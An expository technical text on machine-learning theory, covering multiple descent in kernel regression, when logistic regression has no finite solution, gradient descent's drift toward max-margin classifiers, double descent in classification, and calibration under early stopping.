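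More data can make predictions worse. With 30 input variables, the sum in the bound is 0.37 at 164 data points, rises to 1.03 at 900, and returns to 0.37 only at about 4,930. At 164 points, the fit spreads noise thinly over the many products of two variables. At 900, there are enough data for it to put substantial weight on particular products, but too few to tell which weights are right. At 4,930, there are enough to average out most of the noise. (The constant C can differ between degrees, so these numbers show the shape of the bound, not actual test errors.)

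In Nakkiran and colleagues' Transformer experiments, a larger dataset increased test error by raising the interpolation threshold to the model's size. Here the kernel model fits every label exactly at every dataset size, but the highest degree of polynomial that the data can resolve changes.

### The norm at the peaks and in the valleys

Every fit on these curves has a finite norm and zero training loss. The proof by Liang and colleagues also bounds the norm from above by showing that, with high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least some constant c > 0.

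The proof uses a single term of the kernel, of degree 2ι + 3 or higher. This term's diagonal entries in K stay above a positive constant, and its off-diagonal entries are at most about d^(−(2ι+3)/2) in size, apart from logarithmic factors. Each row has fewer than n off-diagonal entries, and n is at most of order d^(ι+1), so their sizes add up to at most about 1/√d, which is too small to cancel the diagonal. The other terms of the kernel cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue.

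It follows that

‖f̂‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖²/c.

If the labels have a bounded mean square, ‖y‖² is of order n, so the squared norm is at most of order n. I inferred this bound from the proof; Liang and colleagues remark only that the norm is "not easily controlled" when labels are noisy. The inequality guarantees that the norm is finite for each dataset, but not that it stays bounded as n grows.

The same upper bound of order n holds at the peaks and in the valleys. If the kernel has positive coefficients at every degree, we can choose a term of high enough degree that one constant c works for a whole range of d. When d is proportional to n, Liang and Rakhlin's bound on K⁻¹ serves the same purpose. The test error can therefore peak without the norm exploding, unlike in linear regression, where the expected squared norm is infinite at the threshold.

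If the labels are instead noise-free and the target function f* has a finite norm, the norm of the minimum-norm fit is at most ‖f*‖, because f* itself fits the data. Liang and colleagues note that the error is then at most of order ‖f*‖²/n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound falls steadily as n grows, provided ‖f*‖ stays below a fixed limit.

### From an upper bound to proven peaks

An upper bound can have several peaks even if the error does not, and Liang and colleagues left a matching lower bound as an open problem. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime and multiple descent*, calculated the exact limiting test error at the peaks. His horizontal axis is the sample size, expressed as a power of d. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere or on the corners of a hypercube, where every input variable is +1 or −1.

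He and others had already found that between the peaks, when n is between d^ι and d^(ι+1), kernel regression learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree ι to the target. The test error therefore falls in steps as n increases, and peaks can appear at the edges of the steps.

Let B be the number of independent polynomials of degree exactly ι, which is about d^ι/ι!. Let μᵢ be the share of h(1) that comes from degree i, so that for h(u) = e^u it is 1/i!. In the limit of no ridge penalty, the shape of the peak depends on

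ζ = (μ_{ι+1} + μ_{ι+2} + …)/μ_ι,

which measures how strongly the higher degrees act as a ridge penalty on degree ι. The excess risk has three parts. Part of the degree-ι signal is lost, and all of the signal above degree ι is lost. The third part is the variance, which equals a factor V times the sum of the label noise variance and the squared size of the higher-degree signal. With n/B held at a fixed ratio ψ, his formula simplifies to

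V = ½ [1/√(1 − 4ψ/(1 + ζ + ψ)²) − 1].

V is largest at ψ = 1 + ζ, where it equals ½(√((1 + ζ)/ζ) − 1). This peak is infinite when ζ = 0, as for a linear kernel, and finite for a curved kernel.

A variance peak does not always produce a peak in the total error, because the fit is also learning the degree-ι signal at that point. By the formula, the error rises at the start of a step if the noise and higher-degree signal together exceed 1 + 2ζ times the degree-ι signal. For h(u) = e^u and degree 2, this threshold is 1.87 times the signal. The higher-degree signal acts as noise, so peaks can occur even when the labels contain no errors. The noise-free bound of order ‖f*‖²/n does not cover such targets, because a function of fixed size and degree ι + 1 has a squared norm of order d^(ι+1), which is much larger than n.

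Misiakiewicz also gives the limit of the squared norm divided by n, which is finite. His theorem assumes a fixed positive ridge penalty. Letting that penalty go to zero in his formulas gives these values for h(u) = e^u, with a noise variance of 1 and no signal:

| Degree ι | n at the peak | Variance at the peak | ‖f̂‖²/n well before the peak | At the peak | Well after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
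| 1 | 1.72 B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.44 B | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.53 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 1.31 B | 0.53 | 4.58 | 9.42 | 19.4 |

The variance rises and falls again at each degree, but the squared norm per data point keeps rising. In the valley after the degree-2 peak, the squared norm per point is almost twice its value at the peak, although the predictions are much better. So large weights cannot explain these peaks, although they do explain the single peak in linear regression.

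The exact formula also moves the peaks in the example with 5,000 data points. For this kernel, they move from d = 5,000, 71 and 17 to about 2,900, 84 and 29. The simpler rule puts a valley almost exactly at d = 29. Neighbouring degrees overlap when d is this small, so the limiting formula is only approximate too. How closely the plot by Liang and colleagues should match simple powers of d therefore depends on the kernel they used.

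Misiakiewicz proves convergence for typical targets, meaning those with random higher-degree weights, but not for every fixed target. He describes his work as the first proof of multiple descent for kernel regression.

Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*, supplied the matching lower bound for exact fits with no ridge penalty. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere, and their horizontal axis is the exponent γ in n = d^γ. They show that the variance is of exact order

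s·(d^(ι−γ) + d^(γ−ι−1)),

where ι is γ rounded down to a whole number. This is the expression of Liang and colleagues in different notation. At every whole number γ ≥ 1, the variance stays above a fixed share of s however large d is, while between whole numbers it tends to zero. So the peaks are a property of the fit itself, not only of the bound.

They describe the target by a smoothness index b, where b = 1 means that its norm in the kernel space stays bounded and b = 0 means only that its mean square does. They find that the total error tends to zero if b is positive and γ is not a whole number.

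Exact fitting is not always the best method, even when its error vanishes. At γ = 1.5, in the middle of a valley, it achieves the best possible rate only for targets with b ≤ 0.5. For smoother targets, the error of other methods can fall faster with more data. Exact fitting achieves the best rate for every positive b only when n is at most of order √d.

Gavrilopoulos, Lecué and Shang (2024), in *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications*, extended multiple descent to sub-Gaussian inputs for polynomial kernels, again with sample size as a power of d on the horizontal axis. Their upper bounds hold for any ridge penalty, including zero. They also give a single proof for both bounds at finite sample sizes, such as Liang and colleagues' bound, and limits as n and d both grow, which had needed separate proofs.

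They caution that different points on these curves belong to different learning problems, because the limiting results let d grow with n, which changes the input distribution, the function space and the target. They described proving multiple descent for a single problem, with d fixed and only n increasing, as widely recognised to be very hard. The example with 30 input variables suggests what such a curve might look like, but a bound with unknown constants does not prove that multiple descent occurs.

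### Peaks at chosen numbers of features

Several peaks can also appear when the dataset stays fixed and the model grows. In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) construct such curves for linear regression by adding features one at a time and choosing the distribution of each new one. The curves plot the expected excess risk against the number of features d, which is again the number of weights.

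Below the threshold, adding a feature never lowers the expected risk in this setup, whatever the feature's distribution, because the labels depend only on features already included and so even a small model omits nothing relevant. From n + 8 features onwards, one can choose in advance whether the risk rises or falls with each added feature, so any pattern of peaks is possible. The proof first covers labels that are pure noise, then labels that contain a signal with random weights, provided the signal is weak enough.

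Adding a Gaussian feature with a suitably small variance lowers the risk, because the fit can use the new feature to absorb noise. Adding a feature whose values cluster around −μ, 0 and μ with equal probability, with a small spread σ around each, can raise the risk by an arbitrarily large amount if μ and σ are chosen correctly.

The formula for the updated fit shows that an arbitrarily large rise comes from datasets in which all n training values of the new feature are close to zero. The fit then gives the feature a weight of order σ, but a new data point can multiply that weight by μ. If at least one training value is near −μ or μ, the weight shrinks as μ grows, and the added error stays limited. The probability that all n values are close to zero is 3^(−n), which for 20 data points is about one in 3.5 billion. A curve measured from a reasonable number of simulated datasets would almost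 certainly not show such a rise.

Chen and colleagues point out that such complicated curves are rare in practice, and conclude that the familiar shapes come from how typical data interact with the learning method. The order in which one adds the features also changes the curve, as in the example of Belkin, Hsu and Xu.

In an experiment that plotted test error against sample size n, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli found three descents in a model with random Fourier features. One peak occurs when n is close to the number of input variables, and corresponds to the degree-1 peak of a kernel. The other occurs when n is close to the number of random features, which is the ordinary interpolation threshold. As the number of random features goes to infinity, the model becomes a kernel machine and no finite sample size reaches the second peak.

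The choice of norm can also produce extra peaks. Yue Li and Yuting Wei proved in 2021 that this can happen in linear regression with Gaussian features and a sparse signal. As the number of features per data point grows, the test error of the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can have more than two descents.

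## Logistic loss: no finite solution once the classes can be separated

With squared loss, adding features makes an exact fit possible at finite weights, but with logistic loss it can eliminate the finite solution. A linear classifier with few features usually has a finite best solution with a positive loss. Once it has enough features to separate the classes, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound.

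The change happens when the data become linearly separable, meaning that some linear rule classifies every training point correctly. For two classes, Correia and colleagues' condition for a finite solution amounts to requiring that the classes overlap. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, credit this criterion to Albert and Anderson. Minimising logistic loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, so statisticians call the solution the maximum-likelihood estimate and say that it does not exist when the classes can be separated. Candès and Sur set out to find how many features it takes to separate a dataset, which the criterion does not specify.

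### How many features it takes to separate the classes

For random labels, a counting theorem from Thomas Cover's work in the 1960s gives the exact probability. Suppose that any d of the n data points are linearly independent, and let N(n, d) be the number of ways to label them so that a linear rule with d weights and no constant term can separate the classes. Now add another point. For each separable labelling, at least one label for the new point keeps the data separable. Both labels do so exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the new point, and forcing the boundary through that point leaves the same problem in one dimension fewer. Therefore

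N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1).

The solution is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, k) from k = 0 to d − 1. Dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives

P(separable) = 2^(1−n) [C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

which is also the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads.

For 100 data points, the transition is centred on 50 features. Squared loss is still far from an exact fit there, because least squares removes on average only a share d/n of the squared length of random labels:

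| Features d | Probability that the classes are separable | Average minimum of the squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 0.6 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 98% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

With 60 features, we can almost always bring the logistic loss as close to zero as we like, but only by making the weights ever larger. The squared loss has a finite minimiser, but its predictions are far from most of the labels. The dataset therefore has a different interpolation threshold for each loss.

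The transition narrows relative to n as the dataset grows. With 1,000 points, the probability rises from 2 to 98 per cent between about 468 and 532 features. As n goes to infinity, the transition becomes a sharp threshold at d/n = 1/2.

Candès and Sur extend this to labels that depend on the features. They assume Gaussian features with any invertible covariance, and labels that follow a logistic model. If the two classes are equally common, the threshold for d/n is

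h = min over t of E[max(0, tV − Z)²].

Here V is the true score x·w*, scaled to have variance 1 and multiplied by the label, and Z is an independent standard Gaussian. If the labels are random, tV − Z is symmetric around zero, so the expectation is half of t² + 1. Its minimum, at t = 0, is Cover's threshold of 1/2. When a label agrees with the score, V is positive. If this happens more often than not, a negative t makes the expectation smaller. The threshold falls steadily as the signal gets stronger and tends to zero as the signal becomes perfectly clear.

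Unequal classes also lower the threshold. If 90 per cent of the labels are +1 and the features carry no information, the threshold for a model with a constant term is d/n = 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this with 4,000 data points and 50 simulated datasets per setting. A finite solution existed in every dataset when d/n was below 0.24, and in none when it was above 0.28. In this model the threshold is at most d = n/2, and real data with a clear pattern or a rare class become separable with fewer features.

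*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar transition for other models with two outcomes and for elliptical feature distributions, which include the Gaussian. Even when the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite, it systematically overstates the effects of the features if d is a sizeable fraction of n, as Candès and Sur explain in the 2020 version of their paper. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that statisticians' corrections for this bias apply only where the finite estimate exists.

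### Growing weights with a settling direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when the classes can be separated, gradient descent on logistic loss and similar losses makes the weights grow without limit. Let u be a vector that classifies every training point correctly. At any finite weights, the downhill direction of the loss has a positive component along u, so the gradient is never zero. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero. That can happen only if every margin goes to infinity, so the norm of the weights does too, and the loss tends to zero.

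Their main theorem describes the path. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = w_SVM · ln t + ρ(t),

where w_SVM is the hard-margin support vector machine, the smallest weights for which every margin is at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows at most like ln ln t for the exceptions. Dividing by the norm gives a finite limit. The direction of w(t) converges to the direction of w_SVM, which is the max-margin solution, the separating rule whose distance to the nearest training point is largest.

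The margin grows like ln t because the loss flattens exponentially. At a large margin m, the logistic loss and the size of its slope are both close to e^(−m). Each extra unit of margin divides the slope by about 2.7, so the next unit takes about 2.7 times as long to gain. The loss therefore shrinks like 1/t.

The same exponential explains the direction of the weights. If two points have margins of 10 and 20, the nearer one contributes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as much to the gradient. Eventually almost all growth comes from the points with the smallest margins, the support vectors, so the direction of the weights approaches that of a combination of those points with nonnegative coefficients. Together with the requirement that no other point is nearer, this is the optimality condition for w_SVM.

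An example with two data points shows how slowly the direction settles. After each point is multiplied by its label, so that a positive score is always correct, the points are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Here w_SVM = (1, 1/2), since both margins must be at least 1. For the loss e^(−m), in the limit of small steps from zero, the weights after training time t are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

| Training time t | Total loss | Norm of the weights | w₂/w₁ (limit 0.5) |
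|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 8.1 | 0.60 |
| 1 million | 0.00000125 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 1 trillion | about 10⁻¹² | 31.2 | 0.53 |

With squared loss, gradient descent on the same two points converges exponentially fast to (1, 1/2). With logistic loss, the weights approach the same direction but grow without limit, and their direction is still measurably off when the loss has fallen to one millionth. Soudry and colleagues prove that the error in direction typically shrinks only like 1/ln t. This slow convergence is one reason why further training can change a classifier's decisions long after it classifies every training point correctly.

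Zhao compares the max-margin solution to the minimum-norm solution in linear regression, since each is the one that gradient descent selects among infinitely many. The parallel extends to vanishing ridge penalties. Soudry and colleagues recount an earlier result by Rosset and co-workers that, in separable classification, as the penalty on the squared norm shrinks to zero, the norm of the weights grows without limit but their direction converges to that of the max-margin solution.

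*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the direction of the weights still converges to the max-margin solution even when the steps are constant and so large that the loss does not always fall. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that for exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the rate of this convergence from 1/ln t to ln t/√t.

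The limiting direction depends on the optimiser and on the tail of the loss. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin measured with the sum of absolute weights, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam also changes the limit. Nacson and colleagues prove that losses with much heavier tails than the exponential need not lead to the max-margin direction. In the two-point example, a loss that falls like 1/m gives a limiting ratio w₂/w₁ of about 0.79 instead of 0.5, because distant points keep more of their influence.

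### Data that are only partly separable

Some datasets are neither overlapping nor fully separable. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) show that any dataset splits uniquely into a separable part and an inseparable part. The inseparable part has a finite optimum v in the space spanned by its points. Gradient descent converges to v within that space, while in the perpendicular directions the weights grow like ln t towards a max-margin solution for the separable part.

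For example, a dataset might have three points with features (0, 1) and labels +1, +1 and −1, and a fourth with features (1, 0) and label +1. During training, the second weight converges to ln 2 (about 0.69), which gives the label +1 its correct probability of 2/3 at the three conflicting points. The first weight grows without limit. The average loss tends to 0.48, all of it from the three conflicting points. A fitted model can therefore have some sensible coefficients and others whose size reflects only when training stopped.

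With Gaussian features, as in the work of Candès and Sur, partial separation has probability zero. It arises more easily with discrete features, for instance when everyone in a small category has the same outcome.

### Double descent in classification error

A classifier's test error depends only on the signs of its scores, so multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change it. Test error therefore has a limit even when the weights do not, and one can plot it on both sides of the separability threshold. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) does this for logistic loss, and *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) does it for squared loss on labels of +1 and −1.

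Both papers use two models of the data. In the logistic model, the features are independent standard Gaussians, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·w*)). In the Gaussian mixture, the label is drawn first, and the features are the label times a fixed mean vector, plus standard Gaussian noise. The classifier uses only the first d of the D features, so increasing d adds signal, as in the regression model of Belkin, Hsu and Xu. The formulas hold in the limit where n, d and D grow in proportion.

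The threshold is at d/n = 1 for squared loss, whatever the data, but for logistic loss it is below 1/2 and depends on how far apart the classes are. In the Gaussian mixture, let s be the length of the part of the mean vector that lies in the features the classifier uses. Deng and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 0.27 for s = 1, where even the ideal classifier misclassifies 16 per cent of points, and about 0.05 for s = 2, where the ideal error is 2 per cent. With s = 2 and 1,000 data points, around 50 features are enough to remove the finite solution.

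One of the cases that Deng and colleagues plot is a mixture with 200 data points and 600 features, where the mean vector has squared length 4 and is spread evenly over the features. The formulas in the two papers give these test errors:

| Features used | Squared loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (logistic threshold) | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| 100 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| 160 | 36.4% | 28.3% |
| 200 (squared-loss threshold) | 50% | 25.3% |
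| 300 | 26.9% | 19.4% |
| 400 | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| 600 | 10.9% | 9.3% |

(For separable data, the formula as printed by Deng and colleagues has the inequality for the threshold the wrong way round.)

Both losses show a second descent in test error. For logistic loss it begins at 74 features, exactly where the finite solution disappears, so a second descent can occur even when no finite weights minimize the training loss. Deng and colleagues ran gradient descent on 500 random datasets per setting, and Kini and Thrampoulidis averaged over 300 datasets of 500 points. Both sets of simulations closely matched the formulas, though the theory covers only linear classifiers with independent Gaussian features.

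The logistic peak is much lower than the squared-loss peak. Squared loss does no better than chance at its own threshold, while the error with logistic loss rises only slightly at its threshold. Kini and Thrampoulidis find logistic loss generally less sensitive to model size. In their plots, the two losses perform almost identically below the logistic threshold, although in the example above they are three percentage points apart at that threshold. Logistic loss is always better in those plots when d is larger than n.

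Squared loss can still do better overall when the model size can be chosen freely. Kini and Thrampoulidis studied data from the logistic model in which each added feature carries less signal than the one before. The best logistic classifier did better than the best squared-loss classifier when the signal declined slowly, but worse when it declined quickly. In such cases the logistic curve can also rise again after its second descent. Deng and colleagues find that when the signal declines very rapidly, the best model is below the threshold.

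The weights trained with logistic loss diverge, but the logistic test curve can also be related to a finite norm, that of w_SVM. This norm is 1 divided by the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can achieve. In the example, it is infinite at the threshold and falls to 4.3 at 100 features, 1.2 at 200 and 0.45 at 600. The norm of the minimum-norm interpolator behaves similarly around its own threshold, falling from infinity at 200 features to 0.93 at 300 and 0.46 at 600. Each test curve peaks where the corresponding norm is infinite, but the norm does not determine the test error for either loss. Deng and colleagues point out that the usual margin-based measure of capacity keeps improving as features are added, even when the test error rises again.

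Kini and Thrampoulidis also observe that the squared-loss threshold differs from the model size at which the training error vanishes. A least-squares classifier can classify every training point correctly at a smaller model size than it needs to fit every label exactly, and its test error peaks only when it fits the labels exactly. Locating the threshold by training error, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for their image networks, would therefore misplace it for this classifier.

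Extra data can increase the test error under squared loss. With the signal spread evenly and a classifier that uses half the features, Kini and Thrampoulidis find a higher error at n = 0.6D than at n = 0.2D, because the larger dataset moves the threshold close to the model's size. For logistic loss with an evenly spread signal, Deng and colleagues find that more data helped at every model size. They report harm from more data when later features matter less, but their rule for that case, as written, makes the signal in the chosen features depend on d/n, so a larger dataset comes with less signal in the same number of features. This may explain the harm.

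### When the two losses choose the same classifier

In the table, the directions obtained from the two losses get closer as the number of features increases, and with enough features they are usually identical. The reason is the difference between matching a label and exceeding it.

Suppose that the two data points, again multiplied by their labels, are (1, 0) and (2, 1). The hard-margin solution is (1, 0), which gives margins of 1 and 2. An exact fit under squared loss requires both margins to be 1, so the only solution is (1, −1). The negative weight on the second feature serves only to reduce the second point's margin from 2 to 1. In the hard-margin solution, that point is not a support vector, because its margin exceeds 1. If every training point is a support vector, the two solutions are the same.

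The minimum-norm interpolator is a weighted sum of the data points, with weights β = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The two solutions coincide exactly when every βᵢ has the same sign as its label yᵢ. In the example, the weights are 3 and −1, which fails this condition, so the two solutions differ.

With many independent features of variance 1, the test nearly always succeeds. Each data point has a squared length of about d, while the dot product between two different points is only about √d. So the matrix XXᵀ is close to d times the identity, and β is close to y/d. The other n − 1 points shift each coefficient randomly by about √(n/d) of its size, and the largest of the n relative shifts is about √(2n ln n/d). This is below 1 when d exceeds roughly 2n ln n, or about 900 features for 100 data points.

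*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* gives a rigorous condition. For independent standard Gaussian features and any labels fixed independently of them, all points are support vectors with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

d > 10n ln n + n − 1,

which is about 4,700 for 100 points. For features with unequal variances λ₁, λ₂, …, the paper requires

Σλⱼ ≥ 72 (n √(ln n) √(Σλⱼ²) + n √n ln n · max λⱼ + 1).

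If the total variance is large and not concentrated in a few directions, the result holds for all possible labellings at once.

These conditions are stricter than necessary. In one experiment with 529 data points and 12,167 features, 23 of the features had a larger variance than the rest. Nearly all points became support vectors once that variance fell to about seven times the others', a setting the theorem does not cover. Later work removed much of the excess strictness, but the factor ln n is necessary. If d only grows in proportion to n, as in the double-descent formulas, some points will have margins above 1 and the two losses will still produce different classifiers.

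Lai and Muthukumar (2025), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, extend an approximate version to a broad family of convex losses. It includes losses with polynomial tails, which do not generally lead to the max-margin solution at all. They assume independent data points whose features are Gaussian, or are scaled independent sub-Gaussian variables. They bound the distance between two directions, each scaled to length 1: the one that gradient descent converges to and that of the minimum-norm interpolator. With high probability, this distance is at most a constant times the larger of

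√(n/R₀) and n/r₀,

where R₀ and r₀ are the effective ranks of Bartlett and colleagues with no favoured directions set aside. Both must be much larger than n. For features of equal variance, both equal d, and the bound is of order √(n/d). It shrinks whenever d grows faster than n, without the extra logarithm.

Intuitively, when all data points are nearly perpendicular and equally long, little distinguishes one from another, so gradient descent builds its weights from all of them in nearly equal amounts, whatever the tail of the loss. In the earlier example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) are perpendicular but differ in length. Logistic loss and squared loss still lead to exactly the same direction, but the loss that falls like 1/m leads to a different one. Lai and Muthukumar prove that for losses without an exponential tail, exact agreement requires the label vector to be an eigenvector of XXᵀ,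 which random data will almost never satisfy.

They tested the approximation with 100 data points, random labels and between 1,000 and 5,000 features. For exponential, logistic and two polynomial losses, the distance from the minimum-norm direction stayed below the theoretical bound. They caution that their results for general losses have no direct implications when d is proportional to n, so the results do not show that all of these losses produce similar double-descent curves.

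The two weight vectors agree only in direction. Training with squared loss converges to finite weights, while the logistic weights keep growing in that direction, so the two classifiers make the same decisions with very different scores.

### Why classification can succeed where regression fails

With many features, the loss of signal ruins the minimum-norm interpolator's numerical predictions. It can still classify well if the surviving signal is larger than the spurious weight on other features, because classification depends only on the sign of the prediction.

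Take 100 data points and a million features with variance 1, plus one favoured feature with a larger variance λ. The quantity to predict is the favoured feature, scaled to variance 1. In the regression task the labels are its exact values, and in the classification task they are its signs. The million other features act like a ridge penalty of one million, so the minimum-norm fit to the numerical labels keeps a share

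100λ/(1,000,000 + 100λ)

of the signal. In both tasks, the spurious weights add an error with a standard deviation of at most about 0.01. This gives the following approximate results:

| Variance λ of the favoured feature | Share of signal kept in regression | Regression risk, relative to predicting zero | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.83 | 4% |
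| 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 47% |

At λ = 1,000, the regression is nearly useless, yet the classifier is right 96 per cent of the time. The fit to the signs keeps only about 7 per cent of the signal, but this is still nearly eight times the spurious error. In this setup, regression generally needs λ to be much larger than d/n, while classification only needs it to be much larger than √(d/n). Nearly every training point is a support vector at λ = 1,000, so gradient descent on logistic loss ends up with the same classifier.

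*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* proves that, as the number of data points n grows, a model can succeed at both tasks, succeed at classification alone, or fail at both. The features are Gaussian with two levels of variance, and the signal lies in the high-variance ones. The number of low-variance features always grows faster than n, so they absorb label noise harmlessly. The regression failures therefore come from losing signal, not from fitting noise.

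Margin bounds do not reveal the difference. For a classifier with norm B and all training margins at least 1, the usual upper bound on test error is at least about B√(E‖x‖²/n). This quantity is about 0.68, 0.97 and 1.00 for the minimum-norm fits in the table. It hardly changes between the last two rows, although the test error rises from 4 to 47 per cent.

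## Test loss and calibration when the norm grows without limit

Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles every score but leaves every classification unchanged. It also roughly doubles the logistic loss on a confidently misclassified case. If the margin is −5, doubling the weights changes it to −10 and raises the loss from ln(1 + e⁵), about 5.01, to 10.00. On a correctly classified case with a margin of 5, doubling the weights reduces the loss by only about 0.007.

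Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of new cases, with a margin of m on those and −m on the rest. Changing the scale of the weights changes m and nothing else:

| Margin m | Probability given to the predicted class | Test error | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10% | 0.41 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 10% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 100 | almost exactly 100% | 10% | 10.00 |

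The test loss is lowest at m = ln 9, about 2.2, where the predicted probability equals the actual accuracy. Gradient descent on separable data eventually pushes m past any such value, because the weights grow roughly like w_SVM · ln t. If the limiting direction misclassifies a fixed share of new cases, the test loss grows in proportion to ln t while the training loss shrinks like 1/t.

### Separating overconfidence from poor discrimination

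*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits cross-entropy exactly into refinement error and calibration error. The refinement error is the loss that would remain if we replaced each prediction with the actual class frequencies among the cases that received it. The calibration error is the rest of the loss, which comes from predicting the wrong probabilities. In the table, the refinement error is 0.33 in every row, while the calibration error rises from zero at m = 2.2 to 0.18 at m = 5 and 9.67 at m = 100.

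With two classes, the refinement error is at most ln 2, about 0.69, because giving both classes a probability of one half always gives a loss of ln 2. So when the test loss goes to infinity, all of the loss above 0.69 is calibration error.

Temperature scaling can undo an excessive norm with little computation. It multiplies all the logits by one positive number, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. In a neural network, this rescales the last layer. It cannot improve a bad direction, because it doesn't change which class gets the highest probability.

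### Training to convergence and stopping early

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in a model with noisy labels. The features are Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ. There may be infinitely many, but their total variance is finite. The label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·w*)), so the true weights w* have the lowest logistic loss and the lowest test error. Because the variance of the true score x·w* is bounded, even w* misclassifies a fixed share of cases. A linear rule still separates the training data, because Σ has rank at least n.

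They define calibration error as the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the true probability for the same x. This is stricter than the usual definition. Always predicting one half is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense here, since the classes are equally common, but it has a positive error by this measure. If C is the calibration error, then

excess test error ≤ 2√C ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic risk).

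An excess logistic risk of 0.0002 thus guarantees at most two percentage points of avoidable mistakes. The reverse does not hold.

The first negative result covers any sequence of weights whose norm goes to infinity while its direction converges, provided the features vary in that direction. The logistic risk then goes to infinity, and the calibration error stays above exp(−cσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the true score and c is a constant. This happens because the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1, while the true ones lie strictly in between. Gradient descent on separable data produces such a sequence. Ever larger multiples of w* also form one, and they have the lowest possible test error throughout, so the result depends on the scale of the weights and doesn't require training to have found a poor direction.

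For early stopping they prove the opposite. Let u be w* restricted to the k directions that contribute most to the true score, and stop at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of u. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess logistic risk is at most a constant times

√(max(1, tr(Σ)‖u‖²) · ln²(n/δ)/n) + the variance of the part of the true score that u leaves out.

If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms tend to zero for every problem in the model, including those where w* has infinite norm. When ‖w*‖ is finite, stopping later, when the training loss reaches that of w*, gives a faster rate. For d features of equal variance and a fixed ‖w*‖, the bound improves from about √(d/n) to about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

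Finding either stopping time requires knowing w*. Wu and colleagues say that this is not a practical algorithm and present their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. In their simulation, with 1,000 data points, 2,000 features and variances of 1/i², the excess logistic risk and excess test error were both small at a suitable stopping time, and both grew once training began to fit every label. In regression, the minimum-norm interpolator is not benign when the variances decay as 1/i².

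Practitioners usually stop training when the held-out loss is lowest. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimised neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling, then keeping the rescaled model. This gave a lower test loss across several architectures and kinds of data. They also prove that in high-dimensional regularised logistic regression, the two errors are lowest at different penalty strengths.

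### Early stopping limits the norm

The guarantee of Wu and colleagues rests on an inequality for gradient descent from zero on a smooth convex loss L. After t steps of a small enough size η, for every vector u,

‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

Until L(w_t) falls below L(u), we can drop both loss terms, which leaves ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖. The norm of the weights is therefore at most 2‖u‖ during this time.

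The same inequality links early stopping to an explicit penalty. Let u_λ minimise L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖², with λ = 1/(ηt). Moving away from this minimum to w_t raises the penalised loss by at least (λ/2)‖w_t − u_λ‖², so

L(u_λ) + ‖u_λ‖²/(2ηt) + ‖w_t − u_λ‖²/(2ηt) ≤ L(w_t) + ‖w_t‖²/(2ηt).

If we set u = u_λ in the first inequality and add the two inequalities, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving 2‖w_t − u_λ‖² ≤ ‖w_t‖². The norm of w_t is therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of u_λ, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. So training ten times longer corresponds to a penalty one tenth as strong, within these bounds.

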